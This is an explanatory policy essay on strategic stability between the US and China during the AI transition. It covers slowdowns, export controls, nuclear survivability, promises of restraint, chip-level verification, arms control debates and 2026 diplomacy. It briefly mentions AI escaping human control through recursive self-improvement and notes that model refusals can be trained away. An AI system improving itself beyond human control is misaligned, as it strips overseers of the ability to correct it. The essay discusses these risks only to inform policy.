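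The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

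A slowdown uses up A's lead unless B slows down too. Suppose the critical level is 12 months of progress ahead of A, and B is six months behind A. If A halves its pace, it gains an extra year and reaches that level after 24 months. At full speed, B gets there after 18 months, six months before A. For A to get there first, B must slow by more than a quarter.

Export controls are meant to slow B without its consent. In the follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety, but only while the United States keeps its export controls. IFP likewise wants to extend the American lead to gain time and leverage, by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and acting against distillation.

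Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop alone and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The controls that give A bargaining power also lead B to expect that its position will keep getting worse. B may then prefer to act before A offers any terms.

The criticism is strongest against a lead of several years. A lead of a few months gives B little reason to risk a war, but it also allows only a few months of extra safety work. Some of Amodei's proposals could make a larger lead less frightening. For example, in the follow-up essay he suggests legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in control. If B could confirm that A obeyed these limits, it would have less reason to fear A suddenly pulling far ahead. But B would have to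 trust the evaluators, who would report to A's companies, public and government.

### Protecting nuclear forces

B can depend less on A's goodwill by making its nuclear weapons harder to destroy. But doing so can alarm A if it looks like preparation for an attack, so the timing matters as much as the military value.

B would do better, for example, to disperse its forces routinely in peacetime than to wait for a crisis, although this costs more and leaves more weapons outside guarded bases. A gets used to B always keeping several submarines at sea and some launchers away from their bases, but if B sends them all out during a crisis, A has to wonder whether B is about to fire. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against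 raising the American alert level in response, and the exercise ended peacefully.

Decoys can make an arsenal look bigger than it is. In 2021, analysts studying satellite images found roughly 300 new missile silos under construction in China. Some suggested that China might leave many of them empty and move missiles between them, so that an attacker would waste warheads on empty silos. American planners could not assume that many would be empty, and the head of US Strategic Command called China's expansion "breathtaking".

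A 1979 American plan shows how a state can hide where its missiles are without hiding how many it has. The United States would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters with openings in their roofs. It would have uncovered the openings so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles, then covered the openings and moved the missiles again. An attacker would have known there were 200 missiles but would still have had to hit all 4,600 shelters.

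Isolated communications are less likely to alarm A, because printed codes, spare cables and computers with no outside connection don't help B strike first. B can even announce that it has them, as long as it keeps the details secret. But if B also lets local commanders launch without orders from the capital, more people could start a war by mistake.

B can get more warning time by building better satellites and radars. If it uses them to launch on warning, A has to worry about B's false alarms as well as its intentions. Agreements can make false alarms less likely. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. In 2000 they agreed to set up a joint warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened. China gave the United States advance notice before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024.

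A could add about 20 minutes to B's warning time by keeping its missile submarines far from B's coast. A would give up little by doing this unless it planned a surprise attack. But A would have difficulty proving that it was keeping them away, because it cannot show B where its submarines are without making them easier to destroy.

### Promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. The United States would keep its lead but limit how it used that lead. They see a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

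A promise is credible if A would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose dominance would be worth 10 to an aggressive government in A. Giving up 2 now as a gesture of goodwill is little evidence that A will keep its word, because A loses the 2 either way and would still gain 10 by breaking its word. An aggressive government would gladly give up 2 to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. A penalty of 2 for breaking the promise is also too small, since A would still gain 8. The penalty has to be more than 10, and it has to grow as AI makes A richer.

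The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments might have no way to punish a dominant United States. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, none of which would be enough alone.

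The first option is for American developers to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI to behave, so that their models would refuse to help attack it. But developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret model without the rule.

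Hardware could instead keep AI from gaining particularly threatening abilities. Patell and Guest report that this technology could take several years to develop. An AI that can do general research might also invent something A could use as a weapon, even if the AI refused to design weapons. Blocking all such research would mean giving up much of the benefit of AI.

A could change its institutions too. It could, for example, appoint military leaders with a record of restraint and audit any use of models without the usual safeguards. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through "special access programs", and for some of these it can limit reports to a few people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending this restricted reporting for weapons developed with AI. Such a change could backfire by convincing B that these weapons were coming.

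Their final set of measures would give Congress more control over the use of force. Under current law, presidents can begin some military operations without approval if they report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. The Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran in 2025. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", but defined this as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so a new law would need a broader definition. It would also have to cover secret operations, which a president can sometimes report to only eight congressional leaders.

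These measures don't have to convince B completely. In the earlier example, where B would lose 0.15 from war, B attacks if it sees more than a 37.5% chance of ending up under A's control. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A's lead will become decisive and a 90% chance that A would then use it against B. Multiplying these gives a 54% chance of ending up under A's control, so B attacks. If A's measures cut the 90% to 60%, the overall chance falls to 36% and B waits. Reassurance is harder if B is certain that the lead will be decisive, because A would then have to cut the 90% to below 37.5%.

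Patell and Guest also describe three much more speculative measures. A could place many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if A attacked B. A might try to capture the chips, but it would then have to attack two countries at once. A could also build weapons that cannot strike first, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters B's airspace, although A could not use that missile to retaliate either. Finally, A could have some of its AI systems or weapons shut down automatically if sensors detected a first strike by A, but B would have a reason to fake the signal. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of these measures today.

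### Verifying limits on AI

An agreement lets each state check the other instead of trusting it. Inspectors could build up a system of checks in four steps.

1. Each state declares its AI chips, chip factories and data centres.
2. Inspectors compare the declared chips with factory and sales records.
3. Inspectors and intelligence agencies look for the missing chips, using satellite images, power records and spies.
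4. New chips include hardware that reports how their owner uses them, or refuses to do forbidden work.

Even if the world's AI chips were counted to within 1%, a state could hide enough of them to break an agreement that limits training. In late 2026 the world had about 20 million leading AI chips, and 1% of those is about 200,000 chips. Suppose an agreement limits each training run to one million chip-days, the work of 10,000 chips over 100 days. A hidden site with 200,000 chips could do that much work in five days. Current estimates are much less precise than 1%. Epoch's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest.

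*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how the fourth step might work. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, sealed in an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This processor could prove what the owner had used the chip for, or enforce a rule on the chip's future use.

Neither state would trust a processor that the other had designed alone, since it might contain a hidden weakness. They could design one together, or use one from each side and lock the device whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a good reason to make them strong. Duplicate parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of a chip.

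Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending processors to randomly chosen testing sites and taking apart about one finished device in 1,000. The table uses their formula to show how likely inspectors are to pick at least one tampered device, assuming the tampering happened before sampling.

| Tampered devices | Inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | Inspectors test 1 in 100 |
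|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Inspecting a sample of devices is much better at preventing secret training than at preventing theft. A state would need many tampered devices to train a large model in secret, so sampling would probably catch it, but copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one.

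Aarne and Petrie also propose guarantees about the balance of power, which would keep one state from getting too far ahead even if it could. Suppose A has 40 units of compute and B has 10. Their chips could enforce a rule that neither state may use more than 10 units to develop its best models without the other's permission. A could still use its other 30 units to serve customers. Both states would then develop AI with equal compute, although A could run more copies of the finished models.

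A would give up a real advantage under this rule, so it would probably agree only if it feared war or losing control of its AI. The rule also needs a clear line between developing AI and using it, because if A used its 30 spare units to run AI researchers that invented better training methods, it could pull ahead without breaking the limit. B could also abuse its right to refuse permission. Aarne and Petrie consider having each update to the rules expire after a limited time, with a basic set of rules to fall back on, so that one dispute would not shut down everyone's chips.

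Better algorithms are the hardest advance to detect, because a researcher can find one without a large data centre. If efficiency triples every year, the same training run needs only a ninth of the computation after two years. To keep the limit equally strict, the two states would have to lower it from one million chip-days to about 111,000. About 1,100 chips could reach the new limit in 100 days, compared with 10,000 chips for the old one, and a site that small would be much harder to find. If the states left the limit unchanged, each could legally train much more capable models. Aarne and Petrie accept that the thresholds would need regular renegotiation.

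### The case against AI arms control

Opponents of AI arms control can point to the Soviet Union's violation of the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention, which had no inspections, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that Russia did not admit until 1992. As with biology, the same AI laboratory can do both permitted and forbidden work. A closed state might cheat while an open one obeyed, and strict inspections could expose company secrets for the lagging state to copy.

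The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better example for supporters. It allowed inspectors into bases and factories, and the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty held for more than two decades before the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it and left in 2019. AI agreements might not need to last that long if their purpose is to get two states through a dangerous transition.

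Supporters also reply that verification does not have to catch every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said that verification was good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant cheating in time for an effective response. Suppose A needs 12 months to turn a hidden project into a decisive lead. If inspectors find the project after four months and B needs six months to respond, B has two months to spare. If faster AI progress lets A finish in six months, B responds four months too late. The case for arms control is therefore much stronger before AI research speeds up a great deal.

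Another objection is that the leader, A, would lose the most from limits, since it has the most chips and the best models. A would give up its advantage for a promise it may not be able to check. This is a good reason for A to refuse equal limits while it feels safe. The objection is weaker if A believes that racing could lead to war or loss of control, because A might not survive to benefit from its lead.

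### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes a strategy that requires nothing of the rival. The United States would try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the competition takes, and keep its long-term options open. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

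They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The idea comes from the Cold War, when second-strike forces made each superpower more secure. A state with spare data centres, protected power supplies and good defences has less to lose if a rival reaches a breakthrough first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for putting resilience and risk management at the core of American AI strategy.

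This is almost the opposite of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which works only if sabotage can stop a project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the threat of sabotage might make a state hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could prevent the attack.

Resilience alone may not stop B from trying sabotage. In the earlier example, sabotage with a 60% chance of success was worth 0.32 to B, compared with 0.1 for waiting. If A's protection turns some successes into failures but the risk of nuclear war stays at 10%, the chance of success has to fall to 5% before waiting is as good as sabotage. If A's promises of restraint also raise the value of both waiting and failed sabotage to 0.3, the chance of success has to fall only to 20%. Rideout would therefore work better if A also reassured B.

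B might suspect that A is preparing to race ahead, since backup data centres and better defences would also help A survive the response. The strategy is weakest if one breakthrough gives its owner lasting dominance, because better defences might not hold for long against much more capable AI. Its advantages are that A can begin without an agreement and that most of the spending would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

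### What Washington and Beijing have said

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks and report some incidents, but they announced no limits on chips, training or AI capability. At a summit in Beijing in May, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that this phrase covers politics and economics as much as the military balance.

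The US and China went further in Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both but called the technology AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

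Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump had said in September that new guardrails might endanger American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

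Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI security risks together and keep AI under human control, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

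The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment is broader than the one President Biden and Xi made in 2024, which affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk of a war that no leader chose. But neither state can see from outside whether a person or a machine made a decision, and a leader with a decisive AI advantage could order an attack without breaking the rule.

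Washington is meanwhile trying to keep its lead. It tightened its chip controls in the week of the summit, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new controls will test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
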